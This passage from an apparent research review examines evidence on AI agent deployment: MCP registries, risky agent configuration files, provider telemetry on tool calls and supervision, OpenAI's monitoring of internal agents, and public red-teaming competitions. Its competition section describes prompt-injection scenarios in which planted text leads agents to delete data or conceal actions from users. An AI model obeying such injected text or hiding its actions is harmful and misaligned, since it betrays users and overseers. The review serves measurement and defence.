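The percentages are smaller when the denominator includes servers with only one version. About 21% of all listed servers had changed, and 1.7% had moved to a different host. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports similar stability across 120 snapshots of the same registry over 89 days. Three-quarters of the servers never changed their entry. Within 30 days, 11.9% changed something and 3.3% changed their description. An audit of registry entries therefore goes out of date fairly slowly.

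Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation would typically be out of date the same day. This doesn't follow, because most servers never changed and most users don't install a server on the day it first appears. Bharti followed one group of servers from their arrival and found 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week, falling to 6.9 by the tenth week. Many of the early changes are probably developers' corrections to new listings.

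Both studies measure only changes to the listing. None of the 72,606 version records includes the server's tools, so a developer can change what a tool does, or the instructions to the model in its description, without leaving a record in the registry. A red-team test of a server may therefore be out of date even if the server's registry entry hasn't changed.

Silent changes may still help auditors decide where to look. Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity warning compared with servers without one. The comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code, which is strongly associated with warnings, and Kraishan suggests that silent changes and warnings may both reflect immature development practices. But an auditor can see silent changes in the registry without obtaining any source code.

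### Configuration files in public repositories

Developers publish configuration files for coding agents that specify, among other things, which MCP servers to start and which commands the agent may run without asking. In *Scanning the Harness* (2026), Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues at the software company Red Hat examined these files in 3,171 public GitHub repositories. They divided the repositories into 2,660 assembled setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, and 511 collections of skills, which are reusable instructions that may come with scripts.

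Of the 2,660 setups, 409 (15.4%) had at least one of three security exposures:

- 260 named an MCP server package without fixing its version, so a later installation could fetch different code.
- 67 let the agent run a broad class of commands without asking, such as any Python program.
- 101 contained skills that granted similarly broad permissions while in use.

The numbers add up to more than 409 because some setups had several exposures. Setups with an unpinned MCP package make up 9.8% of all setups but 24.5% of the 1,063 that configure any MCP server. The 24.5% figure is more relevant to someone about to copy an MCP configuration from GitHub.

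Kapner and colleagues distinguish three layers of evidence: a declaration exists in a file, the agent's software gives it a particular meaning, and a deployment uses it. If a settings file allows any Python command, for example, a scanner can confirm that the line is there, and the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, explains what the agent does with it. The third layer is whether anyone has used the file on a machine with valuable credentials and no stricter company policy. The researchers scanned for declarations and consulted documentation about their meaning, but they did not measure deployment. The 15.4% is therefore the share of repositories that contain a risky declaration, which could be quite different from the share of agents at risk.

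The same distinction applies to Kraishan's 6.8%. A line of code that accepts connections from any address exposes a server only if someone runs it where strangers can reach it. The internet scans covered only servers that strangers could already reach, which is partly why they found much higher shares without authentication, 23% and 41%.

Kapner and colleagues also found an error in their scanner that shows why researchers need to check separately how the software interprets a declaration. The scanner had flagged settings that let an agent use `find`, a file-search program, without asking. Because `find` can also run other programs, the scanner treated this as permission to run almost anything. A second program, which the team had written to check the first, gave the same result. But according to Claude Code's documentation, the permission doesn't cover the options that run programs or delete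 files. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings.

The second program had confirmed about 99% of the findings it could check across all the audited rules. This was good evidence that the scanner followed its rules correctly, but the comparison could not detect that one of the rules was wrong, because both programs used it. Kraishan's hand labels have a related limitation, because one person made all of them and nobody measured whether a second person would agree.

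The choice of rules affected the result more than the checking did. With all 31 candidate rules, the scanner flagged 25.5% of setups. Restricting it to six rules, three for the security exposures and three for formatting problems, reduced this to 18.9%. The `find` correction and a case-by-case review then reduced it to 17.9%.

### How the repositories were chosen

The Red Hat team began with 9,295 candidates, found through GitHub topics, mentions of agent configuration files, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. These sources favour projects that advertise their use of agents. The team then removed candidates in several steps:

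| Reason for removal | Repositories |
|---|---|
| No agent component found | 3,065 |
| Only written instructions for an agent | 1,633 |
| Only one kind of component and fewer than five skills | 1,322 |
| Duplicates or derived copies | 65 |
| Failed downloads or scans | 22 |
| Removed in a later pass | 17 |
| Remaining | 3,171 |

Most of the first group were irrelevant to the question, but the 2,955 repositories with only instructions or a few components do configure agents, just more simply. If none of them had a security exposure, about 7% of all repositories with some agent configuration would have one, less than half the headline figure. Some of the removed repositories probably did have one, so 7% is a minimum.

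Kapner and colleagues report proportions for their own collection and give no confidence intervals for GitHub as a whole. Private company configurations could be better or worse, because a company may have a security team to review its settings but may also give its agents more valuable credentials.

### The study of 177,000 tools

A registry can also show what kinds of action developers want agents to take. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read data (perception), tools that analyse it (reasoning), and tools that change something outside the agent (action). Human reviewers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

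To estimate use, Stein added monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post about the same study, gives the starting share as 24%. The difference is small compared with the rise, and neither account explains it. Monthly downloads were only about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026, so reclassifying one popular server could have moved the early share by several points.

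The download figures are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, and the matched servers exclude tools that companies host remotely, which users can connect to without downloading anything.

A second problem is that downloads count installations, not tool calls. A developer who sets up an agent on a new virtual machine every morning may add a download each day, while one who keeps the same installation for a year adds only one. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers try out, not the ones they rely on in routine work.

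The third problem, which affects the action share directly, is that Stein counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has one tool for reading a page and nine for clicking, typing and uploading, each installation adds nine uses of action tools and one of a perception tool, even if the agent only ever reads pages.

The 13 most popular servers on NPM accounted for 79.3% of downloads, so the trend depends mainly on a few products. Stein attributes much of the rise to tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. The figures are good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that let agents act, but weaker evidence about how often agents do so.

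The mix of published tools differs from the mix of downloads. Perception tools make up 51% of published tools and action tools only 36%, so an analyst who counted only listings would conclude that agents mostly read information.

In a collaboration with the Bank of England, Stein examined payment tools and found that the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute post gives a starting count of 46, and over 1,200 for January 2026. Payment servers grew about 34-fold in the paper's figures, but tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers don't seem to have gained a larger share. The count also doesn't measure how much money agents moved, if any, and a hobbyist's cryptocurrency experiment and a payment company's official server each count once.

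### Larger counts of published tools

Later studies found many more tools. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the research lab of the AI company Cohere, reports 696,291 tools from seven directories in May 2026. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports nearly twice as many from 17 marketplaces.

| Source | Where the researchers looked | Servers | Tools |
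|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Official registry | 21,643 | 69,027, from 4,238 projects |
| Stein | GitHub and the Smithery registry | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Cohere | Seven directories | 123,069 | 696,291 |
| Tang and colleagues | 17 marketplaces | 124,267 | 1,328,233 |

Stein's count and Cohere's differ partly because Cohere collected its data three months later, when there were more servers. Stein also applied stricter filters, dropping servers that no GitHub user had starred and those whose documentation didn't clearly define any tools. These and other checks cut 73,338 potential servers to 19,388.

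Cohere counted almost the same number of servers as Tang and colleagues, but their tool counts differ by a factor of nearly two. Cohere recorded the tools listed in directories, while Tang and colleagues extracted tools from source code because marketplaces rarely list everything a server offers. Server counts are therefore easier to compare across studies than tool counts.

The studies also differ on what the tools are for. Stein classifies 67% of them as software and IT work, whereas Tang and colleagues place 85% outside software development. Much of this gap probably comes from how the categories were defined. Stein classified tools by the kind of human work they support, and one broad category covered the design and maintenance of IT systems. Tang and colleagues grouped tools by the operation they perform, using 18 domains that include finance and media. A tool that manages files on a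 cloud service could easily count as IT work in Stein's scheme and as something else in Tang's.

### From listings to running agents

Kraishan's study is a census because it covers every entry in the official registry at one time, but that registry lists only some of the available servers. It listed 21,643, about a sixth as many as Tang and colleagues found on the 17 marketplaces. No single marketplace is complete either. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* and found that only 5% to 7% of projects appeared in four or more.

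Marketplaces also list many entries that nobody could usefully run. Guo and colleagues collected 16,950 server entries and discarded 52% because they were placeholders, inactive copies, abandoned projects or otherwise of little value. Tang and colleagues began with 414,733 records, many of which described the same project, and ended with 124,267 distinct projects with accessible code.

Even distinct projects may share much of their code. Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, compared 7,508 MCP projects and checked samples of similar-looking pairs by hand. Among the pairs that scored highest for similarity, 60% were clones by one measure and 85% by another. Because of cloning, a thousand vulnerable servers may contain far fewer than a thousand separate mistakes. This doesn't make a prevalence figure wrong, since every copy has the weakness.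 If many of the servers came from one template, correcting it would protect new servers, but existing copies would still need updates.

Listings also stay in the registry after people stop running the servers they describe. By the end of Bharti's 89 days, only 0.7% of servers had disappeared from the registry, but *Exposed by Design* suggested from its scans that live servers seem to come and go much faster.

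The biggest gap between what developers publish and what people run comes from popularity. Kraishan's percentages give every server equal weight, and half of the servers have one GitHub star or none. A user-centred measure would weight each server by its installations:

$$\text{exposed share of installations}=\frac{\sum_i d_i x_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of installations of server $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the server has the weakness and 0 if it doesn't. Stein's NPM data show how far this weighted share could be from the unweighted one. The 13 most downloaded servers account for 79.3% of downloads, so the exposed share of downloads would be at most 20.7% if none of them had a given weakness and at least 79.3% if all of them did. A careful manual audit of those 13 servers would therefore reveal more about NPM users' exposure than an automated scan of the remaining 1,300 or so.

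In Kraishan's data, 7.5% of servers in the top tenth by GitHub stars had a high-severity warning, compared with 11.1% of all servers, so weighting by use might lower the rate. This evidence is weak because stars record approval, not installations, and because the rate varied irregularly with stars, peaking at 18.6% in the second-lowest tenth.

Weighting cannot correct for servers that are not public. Cohere points out that companies build MCP servers for their own systems without publishing them, and suspects that many of these handle back-office work. Such servers may be connected to payroll records or customer accounts, but no count in this section includes them.

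## Usage records, product indexes and developer surveys

Even a company's private agents send each step of their work to a model provider, unless the company runs its own model. The provider's usage records therefore cover many private agents that other censuses miss, and they show what those agents do as well as which tools they have. The main weaknesses are that the provider sees little of what surrounds the model and that outsiders can't check the analysis against the raw data.

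### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which outside developers use to build Claude models into their own programs. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic counted calls because it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session. It could see that an agent had sent an email, but it couldn't reconstruct the sequence of actions that email was part of.

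Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the calls, so Claude labelled them using the developer's standing instructions and the conversation before each call. Claude labelled 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It also judged that a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and that 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

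The 0.8% is the share of actions that nobody could undo if they turned out to be mistakes. This is closer to a measure of exposure than a failure rate, because somebody presumably wanted to send most of the emails to customers. Although the percentage is small, it amounts to about 8,000 calls in this sample, which is a fraction of Anthropic's traffic.

Judging calls one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. An agent might read a confidential file and, twenty calls later, post a summary of it on a public website. The first call changes nothing, and the second may look like routine publishing to a labeller that judges it mainly on its own.

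Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over clusters of similar calls. The cluster with the highest published risk score, 6.0, consisted of attempts to build hidden code to steal access keys. Other clusters involved moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4).

Anthropic thinks that many of the riskiest clusters were security evaluations, so the census probably counted red-team tests as ordinary use. The company also could not tell whether a cryptocurrency trade that an agent ordered was real or simulated. Both problems would make real-world use look riskier than it was. But Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use that only a handful of customers had adopted would not appear.

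The scores are more useful for comparing actions than for judging any one of them, as Anthropic advises. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk and deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, though someone whose savings were being traded might rate the trading as riskier.

### What counts as human involvement

When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. One cause was human-written text that the agent was only processing, such as a user's message it was checking for abuse. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

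These figures are upper bounds only on the human involvement that was visible to Claude. A customer's staff might review everything an agent produces before it takes effect, in software that Anthropic can't access. If such reviews are common, the true share of actions with human involvement could exceed 73%. Labelling errors inflate the figure, while unseen reviews lower it by an amount nobody has measured. Asking a sample of API customers how they check their agents' work would help to estimate that amount.

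Human involvement also appeared to vary with task difficulty, which the average does not show. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The share without apparent human involvement was therefore about two and a half times as high on the complex tasks, where mistakes may be harder to notice.

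A log of approvals is weak evidence that anyone examined the approved actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant admitted to often approving an agent's requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Another felt that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one. Interviews like these can't show how common careless approval is.

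### Counting calls and counting deployments

Anthropic acknowledges that sampling by tool call gives too much weight to deployments that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit files over and over. A hypothetical provider with 100 deployments shows how much this can matter:

| Type of deployment | Deployments | Calls per week | Irreversible calls per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 10 | 10,000 | 0 |
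| Office agents that read and draft | 60 | 600 | 0 |
| Office agents that make payments | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 10,900 | 30 |

Suppose that each payment agent makes one irreversible payment a week. Then

$$\text{share of calls}=\frac{30}{10{,}900}\approx 0.3\%\qquad\qquad \text{share of deployments}=\frac{30}{100}=30\%$$

In a random sample of calls, about 92% would come from the ten coding agents, which make no irreversible calls. An analyst who saw only the sample would report that irreversible calls are very rare, although nearly a third of deployments make one every week.

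The share of calls doesn't determine the share of deployments, even roughly. If a single coding agent had made all 30 irreversible calls, the share of calls would still be 0.3%, but the share of deployments would be 1%. Anthropic's 0.8% could likewise reflect irreversible actions in a small minority of deployments or in most of them.

The share of calls is the right measure for estimating how many irreversible actions agents take in total, but estimating how many deployments are exposed, the first link in the chain from exposure to harm, requires the share of deployments. If Anthropic knew which deployment each call came from, it could estimate the share of deployments by giving less weight to calls from busy ones. It could also report the share of customers with at least one irreversible call, since it evidently can tell customers apart when it excludes clusters with too few of them. This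 would only partly solve the problem, because one customer may run many agents.

OpenAI's data show this difference in practice. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, with that of ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. It measures use in output tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates. The average engineer at an outside organization produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the tokens these engineers produced.

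Both figures are correct, but they weight users differently. The average counts each engineer equally, so one who uses only ChatGPT counts as 0% and a heavy Codex user as nearly 100%. The heavy user contributes far more to the total, because an agent that works for an hour generates much more text than a few chatbot answers. For legal staff, the corresponding figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

The gap was widest among people with personal accounts:

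| Group, June 2026 | Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

A journalist could use the first row to write either that hardly anyone uses agents or that agents already do about a sixth of the work.

### How people supervise coding agents

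Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so the data on supervision are more detailed there than for the API. In the February study, Anthropic found that the median turn, the agent's work from a user's message to its next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This trend describes the most ambitious uses, and typical use barely changed.

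New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they grant the agent more autonomy and switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

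This is plausible, but selection could explain part of the difference. The approval data covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would separate a change in habits from a change in who remains in the data.

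The February approval rates also reflect a default setting that most users no longer have. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would replace this default on most plans, allowing actions it judges safe and blocking those it judges risky. The company says that in its tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Whether or not that holds in practice, a session can now have a safeguard without a person approving anything.

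A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), gives a better picture of ordinary sessions. The company sampled sessions this time, so a session with 500 actions counted the same as one with five. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average, though sometimes more than 100.

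A model also listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. This matters for approval rules because running a destructive command is usually a decision about how to do a task. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a project may not know that it is about to delete a folder.

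Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in a live system can affect customers immediately, so this shift could make failures more severe on average even if agents failed no more often. The study doesn't test this, as it records whether sessions achieved what the user wanted but has no data on what happened afterwards.

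The study's most important omission is non-interactive use, in which a script or schedule starts the agent and nobody is at the keyboard. Anthropic says this makes up a substantial share of activity. These sessions have the least human supervision, so the study can't support any claim about how closely people supervise Claude Code overall.

Later provider research still measures work more than risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions. Such figures help a red team choose realistic tasks by showing where agents are in use, but they provide little information about permissions or failures.

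### OpenAI's usage data

Johnston and colleagues report that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Growth this fast makes raw counts of agent incidents hard to interpret. If the number of failures per user had stayed the same, total failures would also have grown more than fivefold, without agents having become any less reliable.

Users also gave Codex larger tasks. A model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person, and the share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Part of this increase could come from people sending more requests, which gives each person more chances to include a large one. The estimates come from a sample of 0.1% of individual accounts, drawn only from people who allowed OpenAI to train models on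 their data, so companies with confidential code are excluded.

Johnston and colleagues' data show that their division between Codex as the agent and ChatGPT as the chatbot is rough. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. If an agent is a program whose model chooses and uses tools, then those ChatGPT turns were agentic and the remaining Codex turns were not. Because ChatGPT has far more users, it could easily account for most of the tool-using turns, which a census of Codex alone would miss.

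The authors all worked for OpenAI, two as paid contractors, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis. Stein's download counts for public MCP tools provide a partial check because any researcher can collect them. They also show a strong shift towards agents that act.

### Monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents

OpenAI also published counts of suspicious behaviour in March 2026, based on automated monitoring of its staff's coding agents. Across tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. If the total was between 20 million and 50 million sessions, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 to 50,000 sessions.

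This is unusually good evidence because it has a denominator, even if an imprecise one, and because the coverage is nearly complete. By March the monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. Still, 0.1% of 20 million sessions would be 20,000 sessions, many more than the number with alerts. An alert is also not a confirmed failure or an actual harm, and finding none of the most severe events supports only an upper limit on how often they occur.

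OpenAI's staff are unusual users, too. They know the models well and often work on the systems that produce them. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of them had run five or more agents at once during one week in June. Among users at outside organizations, 67.4% had never run more than one at a time. The alert rate could be higher or lower at an ordinary company, and which it would be can't be determined from the internal data.

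### The AI Agent Index

Researchers without access to telemetry can study what companies publish about their products. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then kept those that could make at least three tool calls without help, change things on a computer, and handle general tasks. Each product also had to be publicly available, be usable without programming skills, and show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

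These rules favour well-known products from large companies. They exclude agents that companies build for internal use and agents for a single field, such as legal analysis. OpenClaw, whose control pages dominated the internet scans of early 2026, isn't in the index because it became popular weeks after the cutoff date. Each product counts once, so ChatGPT's agent has the same weight as one with a tiny fraction as many users.

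For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations, without testing the agent. Eight fields concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%) across the 30 products. Gaps were most common among tools that businesses use to build their own agents, where 66% of safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

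Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 products disclosed no internal safety results and that 23 had no public information on third-party testing. In the index, "None found" means that the researchers found no public information, while "None" means that they confirmed an absence. A product with no disclosed results may therefore still have been tested. For example, an outside company had tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

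The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. A company with good unpublished test results could easily have mentioned them, so silence is weak evidence that it had little to add. A company may also not have replied for legal reasons or because the email reached the wrong department.

The researchers choose the products, but how much they can find depends on what the developers publish. Companies that publish a lot look better documented, but they aren't necessarily safer. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, and it is also one of the eight products with known security incidents or reported concerns. Security researchers pay more attention to popular products, and published details make their work easier.

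The index is more informative about features that a vendor sets for everyone. Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that could work autonomously had none. For business tools, the customer makes many of the important choices. Breeze, for example, requires approval of actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval. A product index can record that both options exist but not how many customers chose each.

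Staufer and colleagues found that only seven products publish both a stable name that the agent gives to websites and the network addresses it uses. Six look to websites like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. A website's logs would therefore undercount agents, especially those that are hardest to tell from people.

### A survey of agents in production

Developers know things that telemetry and product documents don't show, such as who checks an agent's work after it leaves the model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems explicitly in production or pilot use.

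The agents in these responses operated under tight control. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% of respondents relied on people to check the agent's output. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had their agents follow a predefined sequence of tasks. Only one team let an agent explore freely, and only inside a sandbox. Other teams gave agents read-only access or limited them to the permissions of the employee they worked for.

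All the survey questions were optional, so most of these figures cover fewer than 86 systems. Sixty respondents answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about checking. The 74% therefore represents about 23 systems. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 58% to 89%.

The interviewees and survey respondents were not randomly sampled. Pan and colleagues first sought interviews with large technology companies in their professional network, then with smaller companies and other industries. They distributed the survey at two events for agent developers, through an online Berkeley course, and over LinkedIn, Discord and X. Respondents were people interested enough in agents to attend such events or take such a course, and willing to answer some of the 47 questions. For the interviews, the employer's policies also had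 to allow participation, and a company that regretted giving an agent broad permissions had little reason to volunteer.

Restricting the results to deployed systems adds survivorship bias. It excludes projects that companies cancelled after a failure, as well as prototypes, which generally took more steps without human intervention. Several interviewed teams said they had deliberately limited their agents' autonomy to make them reliable. That suggests developers add restrictions before deployment, but deployed agents would also be more restricted than prototypes if the less restricted projects were never deployed.

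The researchers present their results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners deploy agents, not as fixed estimates of prevalence. The interviews are the stronger part of the study for that purpose, because a team can explain why it chose a ten-step limit, and the explanation is useful whether or not the limit is typical.

The survey's 68% and Anthropic's 73% measure different things, so they don't independently confirm that humans supervise most agent activity. The survey figure is a share of systems, based on how many steps an agent takes before someone intervenes. Anthropic's is a share of tool calls with any apparent human involvement. A system that stops for a human after every tenth step would count towards the survey's 68%, even though up to nine-tenths of its actions might go ahead without anyone looking at them.

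The survey also suggests that tight control doesn't remove the conditions for prompt injection. Respondents reported that 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta", along with reading untrusted text and being able to send data out. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed said they currently put quality and correctness ahead of security and relied on restrictions such as read-only access for protection. Read-only access prevents an agent from damaging a database, but not from repeating what it has read to the wrong person. Pan and colleagues are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which could establish how often agents with confidential data also meet the other two conditions.

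## Attack competitions and their success rates

Public red-teaming competitions pay outsiders to attack many models under the same rules. They measure how often an agent fails when someone attacks it, which none of these censuses does. Organizers usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, but a single competition can yield rates from about 3% to 100%, depending on what the number of successes is divided by.

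### How a competition works

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a series of competitions on a website called the Arena. Each participant picks a scenario and a model listed under a made-up name, then tries to make the agent do something forbidden. In one scenario, the agent is a medical clerk, and the participant tries to talk it into revealing another patient's records. In another, a user asks a calendar assistant for local events, and the participant writes one event's description to make the assistant delete the user's 2025 calendar. The agents' tools are simulated.

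Organizers call the attack on the clerk direct, because the participant talks to the agent, and the prompt injection against the calendar assistant indirect.

A program checks whether the agent made the forbidden tool call, and language models judge the conversation when success depends on wording. In the 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge, participants could appeal to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK AI Security Institute. Participants had no reason to appeal when an attack was wrongly judged successful, so appeals corrected missed successes but not false ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the challenge, describes a scenario in which the agent had to avoid French and a participant passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times.

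Anyone can enter, and nearly 2,000 people took part in the 2025 challenge. Of these, 161 shared $171,800 in prizes. The main ranking counted unique breaks, meaning different combinations of model and scenario. The top five each scored 924 out of at most 968, so they had probably run out of combinations that counted, and speed decided their order. This scoring also affects the success rate, because a participant who finds a working attack soon has to move on to a harder target, whereas a criminal would keep using it.

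Attack competitions can attract a lot of effort without large prizes. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025) reports that 621 participants made 370,724 submissions while competing for $10,000.

### Several rates from one dataset

The 2025 challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April and covered 22 models and 44 scenarios. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) published the counts for each model, and together they give

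$$\frac{62{,}137\text{ successes}}{1{,}797{,}957\text{ chats}}\approx 3.5\%$$

or one success in 29 chats. Rates for individual models ran from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The paper also gives a success rate of 12.7% per user session. If both figures count the same successes, there were about 490,000 sessions, with an average of nearly four chats each. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. In scenarios where a successful attack required the agent to take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

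The researchers then built a test from the strongest attacks. They took up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, filtered them with a stricter judge, and tried the resulting 4,700 on 19 models. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten.

| Measure | Divisor | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | Chats | 3.5% |
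| Successful attempts | User sessions | 12.7% |
| Scenarios broken by one selected attack | Scenarios | 20% to 60%, by model |
| Scenarios broken within ten selected attacks | Scenarios | Nearly 100% for most models |
| Scenarios broken at least once in the challenge | Scenarios | 100% |

The 3.5% success rate is an average over all attempts, including those by beginners and people trying ideas that didn't work. The rates for selected attacks apply to someone who starts with attacks that have already worked somewhere. This is realistic for a well-prepared attacker, since working attacks can circulate, but selecting attacks that have already succeeded guarantees a much higher rate. Selection doesn't explain the whole result, because the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the challenge.

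### The competition on indirect prompt injection

Gray Swan's next large agent competition, in late 2025, dealt only with indirect prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants attacked 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. The competition had 41 scenarios, including four in a pilot round that the published success rates exclude.

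In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. In one, the attack had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, which creates two possible divisors:

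$$\frac{8{,}648}{271{,}588\text{ chats}}\approx 3.2\%\qquad\qquad\frac{8{,}648}{67{,}634\text{ submissions}}\approx 12.8\%$$

The judges saw only the chats that participants submitted, so the 3.2% success rate counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure. Some of those may have worked, for example if the participant had already broken that scenario and had nothing to gain by submitting again.

Attack success rates per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference. The gap was much smaller when measured by scenario, with participants breaking Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company choosing between the two models would want both figures, because the rate per chat indicates how much work an attack takes, while the share of scenarios indicates how many kinds of task are open to attack.

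Attacks succeeded more often against agents that use ordinary tools (4.8% of chats) than against agents that operate a computer screen (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, and they suspect that these scenarios looked more like the models' safety training than the others did. If so, the less realistic scenarios may have made agents look more vulnerable than they are in use.

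The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the overall success rate mostly measures what those 50 people could do.

### Repeated tries

An attacker may need to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P=1-(1-p)^k$$

For Opus 4.5, with $p=0.5\%$, a hundred tries give $1-0.995^{100}\approx 39\%$.

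| Tries | At 0.5% per try | At 8.5% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

Participants in the indirect injection competition averaged about 585 chats each, so the lower rows are plausible for a persistent attacker. But real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can give results that are too high or too low.

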